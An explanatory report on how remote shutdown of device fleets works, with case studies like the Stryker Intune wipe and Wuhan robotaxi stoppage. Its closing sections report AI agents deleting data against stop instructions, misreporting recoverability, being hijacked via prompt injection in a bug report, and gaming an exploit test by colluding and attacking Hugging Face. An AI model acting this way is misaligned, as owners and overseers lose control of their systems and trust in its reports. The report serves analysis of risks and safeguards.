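# Mass remote shutdown by an AI system: how it could disable many devices people depend on, and the safeguards against it

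## What is remote shutdown, and how does one command reach a whole fleet?

Remote shutdown is any central command that leaves a device unusable, whether by locking it, stopping it, erasing it or cutting its power. Phones, work laptops, many newer cars and buses, and the inverters that connect solar panels to the grid can all receive such commands. An organisation sends them through a management system, the central service that registers devices and passes them commands and updates. An organisation's fleet is all the devices it can command from one place. People normally control the management system, but an AI system could also send commands through it if its operators gave it access or it gained access some other way.

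If an employee leaves a work phone in a taxi, the employer's IT administrator can erase it from a web page by finding the phone in a list, selecting "Wipe" and confirming. Microsoft describes this sequence for Intune, its management system for phones and computers. The wipe removes all data, apps and settings, including personal ones. The administrator can send the same command to up to 100 devices at a time, and Microsoft gives the example of a school that erases its students' devices at the end of the year. Managed fleets can be much larger, and Apple offers its deployment tools to organisations with anywhere from 10 to 100,000 devices. The attackers who struck the medical technology company Stryker in March 2026 appear to have used Intune's wipe command, according to an unnamed source of Krebs on Security (2026).

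### Why owners and makers want the power

Most reasons for controlling devices remotely are ordinary and legitimate. If a stolen laptop holds customer records, an administrator can wipe it to protect them. An administrator can also restart a malfunctioning computer or run diagnostics on it without visiting it, which matters a lot when many staff work from home.

Lenders want to be able to lock devices remotely as an alternative to repossessing them. Samsung's *Lock and unlock devices and update lock message* describes Knox Guard, a service that lets a lender lock a phone when payments are overdue and unlock it once the money arrives. India's central bank issued rules on 6 August 2026 that limit this practice from 1 January 2027. A bank may restrict a phone, tablet or laptop only if its loan paid for that device, as BasisPoint Insight's *RBI Allows Banks to Restrict Loan-Financed Phones, Other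 Devices After Default* (2026) reports. The bank must wait until the loan is 30 days overdue, tighten the restrictions gradually and leave outgoing calls alone until day 60. It may never block incoming calls, text messages or the emergency function. Once the borrower pays, the bank has one hour to lift all restrictions, and it owes ₹250 for each hour of delay it causes, up to the amount of the loan. These rules depend on the lender being able to restrict a device in stages and quickly undo the restrictions remotely, but some kinds of shutdown can't be applied gradually, and some can't be quickly reversed from a distance.

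Manufacturers and grid operators also use remote control. A carmaker that finds a fault in its braking software can send a corrected version to every affected car, and some safety recalls now work this way, with no trip to a garage. Grid operators have to keep supply and demand in balance from moment to moment, and in some places they can order solar inverters to cut their output when rooftop panels produce more than the network can absorb. Giving up remote control altogether would leave the data on stolen laptops readable, and cars would keep faulty braking software until their owners took them to a garage.

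### From enrolment to execution

The first step is enrolment, which registers a device with a management system and gives it an identity the system can recognise. According to Apple's *Intro to device management*, an organisation can enrol its own devices automatically or add existing ones by hand, and employees can enrol their personal phones under a more limited scheme. The enrolment method determines how much control the organisation gets. Automatic enrolment places a device under supervision, a status that generally means the organisation owns it and that gives administrators more controls. They can also prevent the user from removing the device from management. Under the scheme for personal phones, the employer cannot wipe the device, according to Apple's *Managed Lost Mode and remote wipe*.

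An administrator's account can do only what its role allows. In Microsoft Intune, two built-in roles, Help Desk Operator and School Administrator, can wipe devices. An organisation can add this permission to a custom role, and can require a second administrator to approve each wipe. The account can also belong to a program. Google's *Method*, a reference page for developers whose software manages Android devices, describes a request that an authorised program can send to lock, restart or wipe a phone.

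Google's request names a single device, which suggests how one command reaches a whole fleet. The administrator takes one action on a group, and the management system turns it into a separate command for each device. The system made by Omnissa, another vendor, queues these commands, and each device collects all its waiting commands when it connects. Commands are not always carried out in the order they were queued. In Intune, a command that erases a device or removes it from management takes precedence, and the device ignores any other pending commands.

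To get a device to connect, the management system sends a short notice through a push service, the same sort of channel that alerts a phone to a new message. According to Apple's *Commands and queries*, the device then contacts the management system, collects the command, processes it, reports the result and checks for more. The notice contains nothing confidential and only wakes the device, which then opens its own secured connection, according to Apple's *Mobile device management security overview*.

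Both ends of that connection prove their identity. According to Jamf, which makes management software for Apple devices, the device checks the server's certificate (a digital credential that ties the server to its name) and then presents its own. This design authenticates the connection. Other systems add a digital signature to the command itself, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that any device with the matching public key can verify. Either way, the device can verify that the order came from the right source, but not whether the administrator made a mistake or somebody else was using the administrator's account. This is probably the most important weakness in the whole chain, since a disastrous order from a genuine management system passes every check.

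The device client is the software that receives and carries out the order. It runs with high privilege, so it can do things ordinary apps cannot, such as erase the entire device. Apple builds its management functions into the operating system, and its commands can erase, lock, restart or shut down a device "remotely and immediately". Even erasing can be almost instant. Newer Macs encrypt stored data, so they only have to discard the key to make the data unreadable.

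Being switched off or out of range usually delays a shutdown rather than preventing it. A lost iPhone that is offline begins to erase itself the next time it connects, and its owner can cancel the request until then, according to Apple's *Erase a device in Find Devices on iCloud.com*. Android commands expire after ten minutes unless the sender sets a longer period, and Google imposes no maximum. For Windows computers, Microsoft can store the push notice until the machine reconnects. It also advises administrators to have devices check in on a regular schedule, so that a device that misses the notice can still receive the command. The delay gives an administrator who notices a mistake time to withdraw the command from devices that have not yet received it.

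Over-the-air updates follow a similar route. The maker builds, signs and publishes a new version of the software. The device downloads it, verifies the signature, installs it and usually restarts. The maker tends to keep control of this channel after selling the device. A company car may therefore receive commands from both the company's management system and the carmaker's update service, and the company has little say over the second. A faulty update still passes the signature check, because the maker signed it.

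### Which shutdowns can an administrator undo from a distance?

An administrator can usually restore a device remotely if the device client still runs and can still reach the management system. If either condition fails, somebody has to go to the device.

| Kind of shutdown | What happens | Can the operator undo it remotely? | When does it need a person at the device? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock | The device runs but shuts out its user | Yes, while it can connect | When it has lost its connection |
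| Stop | The device powers off | Only with special hardware | Usually, to switch it on again |
| Erase | Data, apps and settings disappear | In part; lost data returns only from a backup | Often, to set it up or reinstall its system |
| Power reduction | The device runs at lower output, or none | Yes, by lifting the limit | Rarely |
| Faulty update | The device malfunctions or fails to start | Only if it still starts and connects | When it cannot start |
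| Lapse of a required connection | The device disables itself after too long without contact | Yes, once contact returns | When its user cannot restore contact |

Locks seem the easiest to undo, though much depends on who can lift them. According to Apple, only an administrator can turn off Managed Lost Mode on a supervised iPhone. Android seems to give the user more control, since one of Google's error codes covers a phone whose user recently left lost mode. A lock can also make it harder to fix the problem that prompted it. When an administrator locks a phone through Knox Guard, the camera does not work, so the borrower cannot scan a QR code to make the overdue payment, according to Samsung's *Knox Guard operational guide*.

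Stopping a device does less harm to its data than erasing it, but a computer that is off usually cannot receive a command to start again. Some business machines can, because their hardware includes a separate management channel that works even when the computer is off. Most household devices have no such channel.

Erasure varies more than any other type. A recent Apple device can enrol itself again after a wipe if the administrator chose that option beforehand, according to *EraseDevice*, a guide from Addigy, another management software company. An older Intel Mac without Apple's T2 security chip needs a full reinstallation of macOS, and someone has to enter a PIN to get past two screens, according to JumpCloud's *Understand the Erase Device MDM Command*. Microsoft warns that an interrupted wipe can leave a Windows computer unusable until someone reinstalls the system, and that one of the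 stronger settings can leave some machines unable to start.

The method in the last row of the table needs no command at the time of the shutdown. Knox Guard stores a rule on the phone that can lock it automatically after a set time offline, which is meant to catch borrowers who disconnect on purpose. With this kind of design, a long enough failure on the operator's side could also trigger the lock, because the phone might not be able to distinguish the failure from a deliberate disconnection.

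The need for a person at each device matters far more for a fleet than for a single phone. The command that disables the fleet may take a minute to send, but if each of *N* devices needs *t* hours of hands-on work and *k* technicians share the job, repairs take at least *N* × *t* / *k* hours. In a hypothetical but modest case, 10,000 laptops at half an hour each would take 50 technicians 100 hours, or twelve and a half working days, not counting travel.

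### A robot vacuum stopped from afar

Owners can find it hard to tell which kind of shutdown has happened. Tom's Hardware's *Manufacturer issues remote kill command to disable smart vacuum* describes how an engineer named Harishankar noticed that his iLife A11 robot vacuum was constantly sending data to its manufacturer. On his home network, he blocked the servers that collected the data but left the update servers reachable. The vacuum worked for a while and then would not turn on. It ran normally at the service centre, but stopped working again after a few days at home. After this had happened several times, the centre told him the warranty had expired.

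So he took it apart. The hardware was sound, and in the vacuum's logs he found a command timestamped at the moment it had stopped. He reversed the command and restarted the vacuum, and it worked. The service centre had never seen the fault because its technicians reset the software, which removed the command, and then tested the machine on a network that blocked nothing.

This account rests on one owner's reading of one log, and the article includes no comment from iLife. It is decent evidence that a remote command stopped the vacuum, but weaker evidence for the headline's claim that the company disabled the machine because Harishankar had blocked its data collection. He left open whether the cause was deliberate punishment or an automated rule. If it was a rule, perhaps nobody at the company decided to stop his vacuum, and the case falls between a deliberate stop and the lapse of a required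 connection. Either way, he was left with a $300 appliance that only someone with his skills could have revived.

### When one stopped device becomes a mass shutdown

In a mass shutdown, many devices stop working at nearly the same time from one cause, deliberate or not. Four quantities describe how serious the shutdown is.

Authority means both the power to issue the command and whoever holds it: an administrator, a manufacturer, a lender, an intruder with a stolen account, or a program. AI agents, which are AI models connected to tools and accounts so they can act as well as answer, have begun to hold this power too. Microsoft offers several in Intune, where they work under the same system of roles as staff. One identifies devices that seem to be no longer in use, but an administrator must approve before it removes any.

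The reach of a shutdown command is the number of devices it actually stops. This is often fewer than the whole fleet, because some devices are offline, some do not support the command and some are outside the permissions of the account that sent it.

The spread of a shutdown is the time between the first device stopping and the last. If every phone in a fleet is switched on and connected, the spread may be only minutes. Phones that are offline, such as those in drawers or on aeroplanes, get the command later and lengthen it. When the spread is short, nobody has time to react to the first complaints before the other devices stop.

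Dependence is how much people rely on the devices at the moment of shutdown. It depends on the situation as well as the device, and it can change within the hour. A locked phone that would be a nuisance to someone with a second phone is a danger to someone calling an ambulance. For vehicles and medical equipment, the harm also depends heavily on whether the device stops in a safe state, the condition in which it least endangers its user and others.

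## When have many devices stopped at once, and why?

Mass shutdowns have come from intruders, a former employee, a faulty update and, apparently, a manufacturer's own decision. In Wuhan, either a central service failed or the operator's own engineers ordered the shutdown, and the public evidence doesn't show which. The six cases in the table are prominent and have different causes, so they are a poor guide to how often mass shutdowns happen.

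| Case | Devices | Number | Cause | Time to recover | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas car dealer, February to March 2010 | Customers' cars | More than 100 | Former employee | About five days to end the interference | Missed work, towing |
| Viasat, 24 February 2022 | Satellite modems | Tens of thousands | Intruder | Weeks | Lost internet access |
| CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024 | Windows computers | About 8.5 million | Faulty update | About ten days for 99% | Cancelled flights, disruption to hospitals and businesses |
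| Deye, November 2024 | Solar inverters | Unknown | Apparently the maker's decision | Unclear | Owners lost use of their solar equipment |
| Stryker, 11 March 2026 | Laptops, phones, virtual servers | Nearly 80,000 (press) or over 200,000 (attackers) | Intruder | About a month | Disrupted production and orders, some postponed operations |
| Baidu, Wuhan, 31 March 2026 | Driverless taxis | At least 100 | Disputed | Passengers out by the next morning; partial service after four months | Stranded passengers, rear-end collisions, no reported injuries |

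### Stryker: an intruder in the management system

Stryker, which makes surgical tools, implants and hospital beds, has about 56,000 employees. On 11 March 2026, attackers erased many of the company's own computers and phones through Microsoft Intune, the system it used to manage them. In a letter signed by its chief executive five days later, Stryker (2026) confirmed that the attackers had used Intune and said the wipe had disabled laptops, mobile devices and virtual servers (servers that exist only as software on shared machines). The erase commands were genuine Intune commands, so the management software on the devices carried them out.

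Stryker gave no number of devices in its letter. The best available figure comes from a source who told the technology news site BleepingComputer that the attackers erased nearly 80,000 devices between 5:00 and 8:00 a.m. UTC (Paganini, 2026, *Attack on Stryker’s Microsoft environment wiped employee devices without malware*). That is an average of more than 400 a minute. The attackers had taken over an administrator's account and created another with wider powers.

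A group calling itself Handala claimed responsibility and gave a much higher figure of more than 200,000 servers, mobile devices and other systems. Handala presents itself as an activist group, but the security company Palo Alto Networks links it to Iran's intelligence ministry. Handala described the attack as retaliation for a 28 February missile strike on an Iranian school that killed at least 175 people.

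The lower figure is more believable, although it rests on one unnamed source. Handala had an obvious reason to exaggerate. It also claimed to have shut Stryker's offices in 79 countries, but Krebs on Security noted on the day of the attack that the company's website listed staff in only 61. Nearly 80,000 devices would be about 1.4 per employee, which is plausible for a company that hands out laptops and phones. More than 200,000 would be at least 3.6 per employee, which is hard to believe unless a large share were servers.

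Stryker sent home more than 5,000 workers in Ireland, its largest base outside the United States, and employees there used WhatsApp to find out when they could return. An unnamed employee told the Irish Examiner that the attack had also wiped any personal phone with Outlook on it. If so, some staff had probably enrolled their phones under an arrangement that gave Stryker more control than Apple's scheme for personal phones allows, perhaps without realising what they had agreed to.

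For the first several days, Stryker said it had found no malware, and much of the press coverage repeated this. On 23 March it corrected this in its *Customer Updates* (2026), reporting that investigators had since found a malicious file that the attackers used to run commands and hide their activity. The file couldn't spread by itself. The discovery doesn't change the explanation that the attackers wiped the devices through Intune, but it suggests they had made some effort to avoid notice beforehand.

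Stryker's medical products kept working. The company said its connected beds and LIFEPAK defibrillators operated independently of the corporate network, and its Mako surgical robot had no network connection. Several of its hospital software products ran on Amazon's or Google's cloud services, separate from the Microsoft systems that the attackers had entered. Most of this information comes from Stryker, which had an incentive to reassure hospitals, but the company addressed its products individually, and nothing in the later reporting contradicts its account.

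The attack still affected patients by disrupting the supply of parts. Stryker's electronic ordering system went down, so hospitals had to order by hand through sales representatives. Shipping delays held up implants made for individual patients, and hospitals rescheduled some operations planned for the week of 16 March. Britain's National Health Service set up an interim ordering system, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

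Stryker took about a month to recover. Whooley (2026) reported on 10 April, in *Stryker operations fully restored after cyberattack*, that the company's global systems were fully working again. Stryker told investors that the attack had materially affected its first-quarter earnings but probably wouldn't materially affect its full-year earnings. By then the US cybersecurity agency had urged other companies to tighten access to their management systems, according to TechTarget's *CISA urges companies to bolster Microsoft Intune systems after Stryker cyberattack*.

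### Viasat: modems that could no longer get online

Four years earlier, attackers had used a similar method on customers of the satellite company Viasat. On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began, they entered the part of the KA-SAT network from which its operators managed customers' modems. Viasat reported the following month that the attackers had sent legitimate management commands to a large number of modems at once. The commands overwrote data that the modems needed to connect. Several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe lost internet access. The European Union, Britain and the United States publicly blamed Russia that May.

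The disruption extended beyond Ukraine to Germany, where the manufacturer Enercon lost remote monitoring of about 5,800 wind turbines that relied on the satellite link. The turbines kept generating electricity because they could run without instructions from a control centre.

Viasat said the commands had not made the modems permanently unusable, but many customers still needed new ones. Within about five weeks, the company had shipped nearly 30,000 replacements to distributors.

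### Wuhan: a failed connection, or an order to stop?

On the evening of 31 March 2026, driverless taxis from Apollo Go, the ride-hailing service of the technology company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads across the Chinese city of Wuhan. Police began receiving reports at around 8:57 p.m., according to *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption* (Zhang, 2026). Videos showed cars stopped on main roads and elevated highways with their hazard lights flashing while other drivers steered around them.

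A traffic police officer said at least 100 robotaxis had stopped, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). 数智研究社's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese commentary published a hundred days after the outage, gives 80 to 100, while Carscoops gives around 200. Police reported no injuries, although several cars seem to have been in rear-end collisions.

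Passengers' experiences also varied. One man's car told him to stay belted in and said staff would arrive in five minutes. When nobody had come after ten, he pressed the emergency button, reached an operator within seconds, opened the door and walked away. Another passenger, Lu Guanggu, was in a car that stopped on an elevated ring road. According to Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, his doors would also open, but he didn't dare step out into fast traffic. Customer service didn't answer his repeated calls, and after about half an hour an automated voice blamed a "network issue".

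According to HK01's *蘿蔔快跑癱瘓？*, Lu's car drove itself to the side of the road shortly after 10 p.m., when he had been stuck for nearly two hours, and he left only after 11 p.m., once police and an Apollo Go driver had reached him. If those times are right, he waited closer to three hours than the two most reports mention, and his car stopped well before the first calls to the police. Lu may not remember the times exactly, but the stoppage may have been less sudden than the police timing suggests.

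The police cited a suspected "system failure" and gave no further detail. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thought the cars had most likely lost communication with Baidu's central system, since a fault in the driving software would be less likely to stop so many cars at once. The commentary by 数智研究社 presents the same explanation as fact. According to this explanation, the lost connection triggered what the industry calls a minimum-risk strategy, a built-in rule that makes a driverless car stop when it can't safely continue.

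The other explanation is that Baidu engineers who wanted to collect data ordered moving cars to halt on the spot, without authorisation. NOWnews' *中國百輛「蘿蔔快跑」癱瘓釀事故初步原因曝！傳北京停發牌照* attributes this finding to a preliminary investigation, relaying reporting by Nikkei Asia and Reuters. Carscoops attributes the same account to an unnamed source.

The second account deserves somewhat more weight because it reportedly comes from investigators, whereas Zhu was reasoning from the outside within a day or so of the event. It also fits with Lu's car still being able to drive itself to the roadside later in the evening, but this is weak support, since a car that had lost its connection might have done the same once the connection returned. The city's transport bureau promised in April to publish its findings, and the investigators' final report was due by the end of May. In early September Baidu had still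 not disclosed the specific cause, according to 金融科技日报's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

The right safeguard depends on the cause. If the connection failed, Baidu needs cars that can pull over safely without it. If engineers sent the order, requiring a second person's approval, or limiting how many occupied cars one command can stop, might have prevented most of the trouble. In either case, the cars ended up in live traffic, which is far from a safe state.

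Baidu suspended the service throughout Wuhan on 1 April, and China reportedly paused new robotaxi permits while it reviewed the industry. In August residents of three outlying districts found they could book rides again, although some in Caidian, one of the three, waited a long time without getting a car. The four-month gap reflects an investigation and a cautious return to the roads, so it doesn't show how long it took to get the cars moving.

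A similar stoppage happened before the one in Wuhan. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and driverless taxis run by Waymo, a sister company of Google, stalled in the streets. The shared cause in that case came from outside the company.

### A former employee, a bad update and a maker's decision

The oldest and smallest case involved Texas Auto Center, a dealer in Austin that sold cars on credit and fitted them with a box that could block the ignition or sound the horn if the buyer fell behind on payments. In late February 2010, customers who had paid on time began to complain that their cars wouldn't start or that their horns wouldn't stop. More than 100 cars were affected over about five days. Some owners missed work, and some had to call tow trucks. The trouble ended when the dealer reset its employees' passwords. Police then arrested a man the dealer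 had recently laid off. The dealer had closed his account when he left, but police said he had used a colleague's.

The box could not stop a car that was already running. Its designers presumably had in mind borrowers who were behind on their payments, but the limit also protected drivers from a misuse the dealer had not foreseen.

CrowdStrike's outage was far larger, and it was an accident. The company's security software runs with deep access to Windows, and on 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent out a configuration update to help the software recognise new threats. The software expected 20 pieces of input from this type of update but received 21. It then tried to read memory it should not have accessed, which crashed Windows. Many machines crashed again each time they restarted. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows computers.

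CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. This protected computers that had been off or disconnected until then, but it did little for those that couldn't stay on long enough to receive the correction. Someone had to start many of these in a special mode and delete the faulty file by hand. CrowdStrike reported that about 99% of its Windows installations were back online by 29 July, ten days after the update. In the meantime, airlines cancelled thousands of flights and some hospitals postponed procedures.

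Less is publicly known about the case of Deye, a Chinese manufacturer of solar inverters, than about the others. In November 2024, owners in the United States reported that their inverters had stopped working and displayed a message that they were not allowed to be used there. An American company, Sol-Ark, held the rights to sell Deye's inverters in that market, and the affected machines had apparently come through other sellers. There is no reliable count of them. As with the robot vacuum, it is unclear whether somebody sent a command or an automatic rule took effect. Unlike the borrowers in Texas, the owners had bought their equipment outright, so debt does not explain the lock.

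### How the cases compare

In at least four of the cases, the devices stopped because they obeyed a genuine command or update. The Stryker wipes and the Viasat commands came through the proper management systems, the Texas commands came through a valid account, and the CrowdStrike update came from the company itself. Checking the source of the command or update would not have prevented any of these four shutdowns. The Deye inverter case probably belongs in the same group, as does the Wuhan case if the engineers did send the command.

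Stopping the devices was also much faster than restoring them. The attack on Stryker took about three hours, and the company needed about thirty days to recover. CrowdStrike's faulty update was available for little more than an hour, but repairs went on for over a week. The Texas case is the exception, partly because the interference was spread over several days and partly because nobody had erased or broken anything. The boxes in the cars still worked once the dealer had shut out its former employee. Recovery therefore seems to have depended at least as much on the kind of shutdown as on the number of devices.

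Whether a shutdown was deliberate is a poor guide to how many devices it stopped. CrowdStrike accidentally stopped about a hundred times as many devices as the Stryker attackers did. An accident can spread through a supplier's update service to thousands of separate organisations, while an intruder in one company's management system normally reaches only that company's devices. An intruder in a large supplier's update service could do deliberate damage on the wider scale, though none of these six cases is an example of that.

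The damage tended to stop where one system was separate from another. Stryker's defibrillators didn't depend on its office network, and Enercon's turbines could run without their satellite link. CrowdStrike's update didn't affect computers running macOS or Linux. Much of this separation existed for ordinary commercial or technical reasons, so the protection was partly luck, and an organisation can't assume it has the same protection without checking.

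### Has an AI system ever decided to shut down a fleet?

Nothing in the public accounts of these six cases shows that an AI system decided to stop the devices. People carried out the attacks on Stryker and Viasat and the interference in Texas. A software error caused the CrowdStrike outage, and Deye's shutdown appears to have been a commercial decision, even if an automatic rule put it into effect.

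The Wuhan robotaxi stoppage comes closest to a mass shutdown by an AI system, because AI drives the cars. The OECD's *Baidu Robotaxi System Failure Strands Passengers in Wuhan*, an entry in its database of AI incidents, classes the stoppage as harm from an AI system's malfunction. The entry is AI-generated and gives no evidence about what triggered the stop. The AI Incident Database's *Entity* page on Baidu uses more cautious wording, listing a "reported system failure". Both databases include events in which an AI system was involved in harm, not only those in which it chose to cause harm. If the cars lost their connection, each one followed a rule that engineers had written in advance. If engineers sent a command, people made the decision and the driving software carried it out.

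These six cases don't rule out the possibility that an AI system has shut down a fleet on its own initiative. A small incident inside one company might never become public, and even in a well-known case the public may not learn what issued the command. Five months after the Wuhan stoppage, Baidu had not said publicly whether its own staff had ordered it.

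## How could an AI system get this power and come to misuse it?

An AI system could shut down a fleet of devices only if it had authority over them and something led it to misuse that authority. An agent with wide permissions may work for years without trouble, and one that ignores its instructions can do little to a fleet it can't reach. No public case yet involves both such authority and its misuse on a large scale, so most of the evidence comes from agents that deleted or broke into things other than devices.

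### Authority that an organisation grants

In November 2025 Microsoft announced three AI agents for Intune, the management system that the Stryker attackers later used, and predicted that administrators would soon receive requests from agents as well as people. One agent looked for devices that had left Intune but were still listed in the company's directory. According to Microsoft's *Device Offboarding Agent*, this agent could list up to 10,000 devices with reasons for removing them. Once an administrator approved, it disabled the directory entries, which cuts a device off from company accounts without erasing it, and left any further steps to the administrator. Microsoft withdrew the agent on 1 June 2026.

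SoftwareOne (2026), a software reseller, reported that the Change Review Agent was still in public preview at the end of that month. The agent assesses scripts, short programs that one administrator wants to run on Windows computers and a second must approve. According to Microsoft's *Use the Change Review Agent*, it recommends approving or rejecting each request, or prompts for more information, and an administrator decides. In a practitioner's test described in MSEndpointMgr's *Security Copilot agents in the Intune admin center* (2026), the agent rated a script as medium risk because supporting information was missing, although the script itself was available to read. This raises doubts about how closely the agent reads scripts. Careless reviews would weaken the protection of requiring a second person's approval.

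The remaining Intune agents suggest settings and rank security weaknesses. Microsoft's documentation describes no way for any of them to lock or wipe a device on its own. But the Change Review Agent works with the identity and permissions of an administrator's account, and nobody can pause or stop it partway through a run. If that account can wipe devices, its permissions won't prevent the agent from doing so, and protection depends on the limits Microsoft has built into the agent. Microsoft advises customers to set up its agents with the least powerful role that is sufficient, which would mean the account's permissions also limit what the agent can do.

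An organisation can also connect its own agent to a management system, as it can any other authorised program. Microsoft's limits on its own agents wouldn't apply, so the organisation would have to decide which commands the agent could send and which needed a person's approval.

### Authority that comes with running the fleet

Some jobs require the power to stop devices. An AI agent that manages devices through Microsoft Intune can do useful work without permission to wipe them, but a robotaxi dispatch system has to be able to redirect cars or hold them in place as it assigns them to passengers and moves them around a city. An AI system put in charge of a city's robotaxi dispatch could therefore stop every car in the fleet from its first day, even if nobody had discussed whether it should have that power.

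The Wuhan stoppage gives an idea of what could happen if an AI dispatcher misused its power, although there is no evidence that one caused it. Software that controls when solar inverters reduce their output has similar power. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of this work AI models do today and how much conventional scheduling software still does.

### Authority obtained through weak checks or intrusion

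*One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, wanted to steer his DJI robot vacuum with a PlayStation controller and used an AI coding assistant to work out how it communicated with DJI's servers. He obtained the credential that proved he owned his vacuum, but the servers treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries. He could watch through their cameras, listen through their microphones and compile floor plans of strangers' homes. He reported the flaw instead of exploiting it.

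The AI tool helped Azdoufal do something that might otherwise have taken more specialised knowledge, but it didn't go looking for other people's vacuums. The fault was in DJI's servers, which didn't limit the credential to one machine. Lichtenberg mentions ways to spy on the owners but doesn't say whether Azdoufal could have stopped their vacuums. It seems quite possible, since Azdoufal had set out to drive his own vacuum through the same servers. An AI agent given the same innocent task might have ended up with the same access, perhaps without its owner noticing.

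An AI system could also get this power by breaking into the systems that control devices. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, released that September, can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems. With the right tools and access, it can do this without a person guiding each step. OpenAI says it strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions in response. The company benefits from a reputation for powerful models, but an earlier incident provides some evidence for its claims. In June 2026, agents running inside OpenAI gained full administrator access to an internal store of software packages, from which other agents installed their tools. An AI system with similar access to a manufacturer's update service might be able to disable its customers' devices.

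### Mistakes by agents with genuine access

Summer Yue directs safety and alignment work at Meta's superintelligence lab. In February 2026 she was trying out OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that runs on a person's own computer and can act across their accounts. She had told it to confirm before acting, but it began deleting her email in bulk and carried on when she messaged it to stop. She couldn't halt it from her phone and had to run to the computer, as Krebs on Security (2026) reports. Yue said the agent had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that the software condensed the agent's working record to make room and dropped her instruction.

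In July 2025, an agent made by the software company Replit similarly deleted a live database, although Jason Lemkin, an investor who was using it to build an application, had told it to change nothing without permission. It then told him, wrongly, that he couldn't restore the data. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company began separating customers' test databases from their live ones.

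Both accounts come from the users themselves, and two anecdotes can't show how often such mistakes happen. But similar mistakes could happen in much the same way with a fleet of devices. An agent with permission to wipe phones needs no more skill to do it than to delete email, and the management system would accept the command as genuine. Yue and Lemkin had both relied on telling the agent what they wanted. An approval step built into the management system would still work if the agent lost track of those instructions.

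Yue's experience also suggests that a successful trial on fifty laptops may be weak evidence of what the same agent will do with fifty thousand. Probably fewer organisations have let an agent wipe devices than have let one edit code or tidy an inbox, which may be why no comparable accident with a fleet of devices has become public.

### Instructions hidden in what an agent reads

AI models receive both instructions and information as text, and they don't reliably tell the two apart. An outsider can exploit this by putting an instruction in a web page, email or document that an agent will read. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

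In early 2026, an instruction hidden in a bug report helped an attacker put software on thousands of computers without their owners asking for it. The makers of Cline, an AI coding assistant, were using another AI system to sort bug reports from the public, and the attacker hid the instruction in the title of one report. The attacker then exploited several other weaknesses to add a package to an official Cline update, according to the security firm Grith, as reported by Krebs on Security. Computers that took the update received a copy of OpenClaw with full access to the system.

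This is perhaps the most worrying precedent for fleets, because a sentence from a stranger led to a genuine update that many devices accepted. The AI system was only the first step, and the attacker still needed ordinary security failures to get further. An agent with direct authority over a fleet might make those later steps unnecessary. It could easily read text written by outsiders, such as help-desk tickets, device names chosen by users, or comments in a script. Microsoft has anticipated the problem to some extent, since its documentation for the Change Review Agent lists an error for detected prompt injection attempts.

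The software developer Simon Willison warns that an agent is open to data theft if it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to communicate with the outside. To disable a fleet of devices, an attacker would need only an agent that reads untrusted text and can send commands to the devices, even if it can't send messages outside the company.

### A malicious owner

The person in charge of an AI system may want to cause harm. In February 2026, Amazon's cloud division described a Russian-speaking attacker who had used several commercial AI services to break into more than 600 network security appliances in at least 55 countries over five weeks. Krebs on Security reports that Amazon judged the attacker to have little technical skill. AI helped the attacker plan the attacks and build the tools, and made it possible to work on a large scale. When the attacker met better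 defences, they usually moved on to an easier target.

Amazon's findings are good evidence that AI lowers the skill and effort needed to reach the controls of many organisations, although they concern people breaking into devices rather than switching them off. AI would help much less with the shutdown itself. The people who wiped Stryker's devices needed about three hours once they had an administrator's account, and there is no public sign that they used AI. A manufacturer or lender that wanted to disable its own customers' devices would already have such an account. An AI agent might still help, because the company would no longer need staff to cooperate, and staff could refuse or warn somebody.

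### Agents that pursue a task beyond its limits

An agent can also cause harm by pursuing a legitimate task through means that its operators never allowed. The security specialist Schneier (2026) calls this "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*. The largest known case happened at OpenAI in July 2026. The company had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether an agent can exploit one specified flaw in a piece of software. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation. The test's designers estimated that around 30–40% of the programs were impossible to exploit in the specified way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and found that they could leave one another messages in a shared store of software packages.

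*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest outside account. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Over six days at OpenAI's premises, they examined more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. Roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were mainly looking for clues about how ExploitGym would score their work, and by early 12 July they had reached private databases and code. Agents joined the attack even though they acknowledged in their recorded reasoning that it was unethical and outside their task.

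About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with its cyber classifiers, the filters that block hacking, turned off. The investigators thought these filters would probably have stopped many of the actions. The smaller details are less certain, because the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that made mistakes, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

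The agents weren't trying to disable Hugging Face, but some did try to disable the programs they were supposed to be testing, hoping that an easier version would load instead. An agent in charge of a fleet of computers might also use a shutdown as a means to its goal. If its operators told it to get every computer onto the latest software, for example, wiping the machines that failed to update would improve its results.

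The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found similar behaviour on a smaller scale later that month. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which agents from seven models had to attack a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given them live internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. In ten runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions in total against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for nine of those runs, about one in five of the 43 it was given. The tenth was one of 35 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol.

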